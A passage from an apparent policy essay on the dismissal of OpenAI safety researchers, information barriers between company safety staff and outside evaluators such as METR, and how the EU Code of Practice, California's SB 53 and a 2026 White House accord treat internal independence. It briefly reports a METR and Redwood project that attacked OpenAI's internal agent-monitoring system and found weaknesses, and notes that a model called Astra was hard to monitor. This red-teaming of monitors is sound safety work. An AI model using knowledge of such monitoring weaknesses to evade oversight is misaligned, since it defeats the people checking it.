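On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. They denied leaking information for an article in *The Information* about how hard Astra was to monitor. They wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, and that Korbak had tried to follow the rules as they stood. They said Balesni had kept his managers informed and had removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

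They asked OpenAI to keep its promise on outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluation. The day before, an unnamed research leader had told staff in a memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

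The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. If OpenAI's account is accurate, it enforced a confidentiality rule that any company handling dangerous technology needs, but if the researchers' account is accurate, it punished at least two people for doing their jobs. In both accounts, the barrier is between OpenAI's safety staff and the people who check the company from outside. It can impede safety work even if the dismissals were justified, because an employee who doesn't know which conversation got Korbak fired has good reason to tell METR less.

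A developer could keep a log of what its employees may share with an outside evaluator, including who approved each exception and when. Banks keep a similar log when they let an analyst receive confidential information from across an internal barrier. Both the employee and the company could then use the log to show whether a disclosure was approved.

Caputo's protections might also have changed how the dismissals happened. If only the board could remove a safety employee, and only for cause, managers would have had to justify the dismissals to directors first. But mishandling confidential information is an ordinary reason to dismiss someone, so the three might have received a fair hearing and still lost their jobs.

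METR's *Updates* lists a project published on 22 October, after the dismissals, in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. They may have done some or all of that work before the dismissals, so the project is only weak evidence that access continued afterwards.

### What the rules require

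The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to requiring separation inside a company. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Gomez and colleagues explain that Commitment 8 requires signatories to decide and document who is responsible for checking that they manage the most serious risks adequately. The company must report the results to its board or an equivalent body, but it can choose whether employees or outsiders do the checking.

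Signatories can also presume they have met this part of the commitment if they adopt an arrangement described in the Code. Under this arrangement, an executive who monitors risk management must not also be responsible for core activities that create the risk, such as research and product development. Someone else is responsible for assurance, with support from an internal audit team or its equivalent. Signatories should also give staff who assess risks enough independence and set incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking.

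These are all forms of structural independence. The rule on executives could matter at OpenAI, where safety teams now report to a vice president of research and safety. If that vice president were also the executive who monitors risk, the arrangement would fit poorly with the Code's model, but OpenAI could give the monitoring role to someone else.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, relies more on disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches a list of subjects, and must then follow it. The list includes using outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, reviewing those assessments before deployment, and internal governance practices that ensure the company follows its own procedures. The law doesn't specify which executive a developer's evaluators should report to or who should set their pay.

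SB 53 also protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against these employees for reporting a serious danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to deal with it. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The protection against retaliation doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR, so an employee in Korbak's position couldn't rely on it when talking to METR.

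The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

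Neither the EU Code nor SB 53 requires an information barrier between safety and commercial staff, and the reported terms of the accord don't include one. A company can easily keep a promise to form a safety team in name only, as the argument over whether OpenAI still had a Preparedness team suggests. The promise to hire auditors could have more effect, but its value will depend on who chooses and pays them, what they can see and whether the company can redact their findings.
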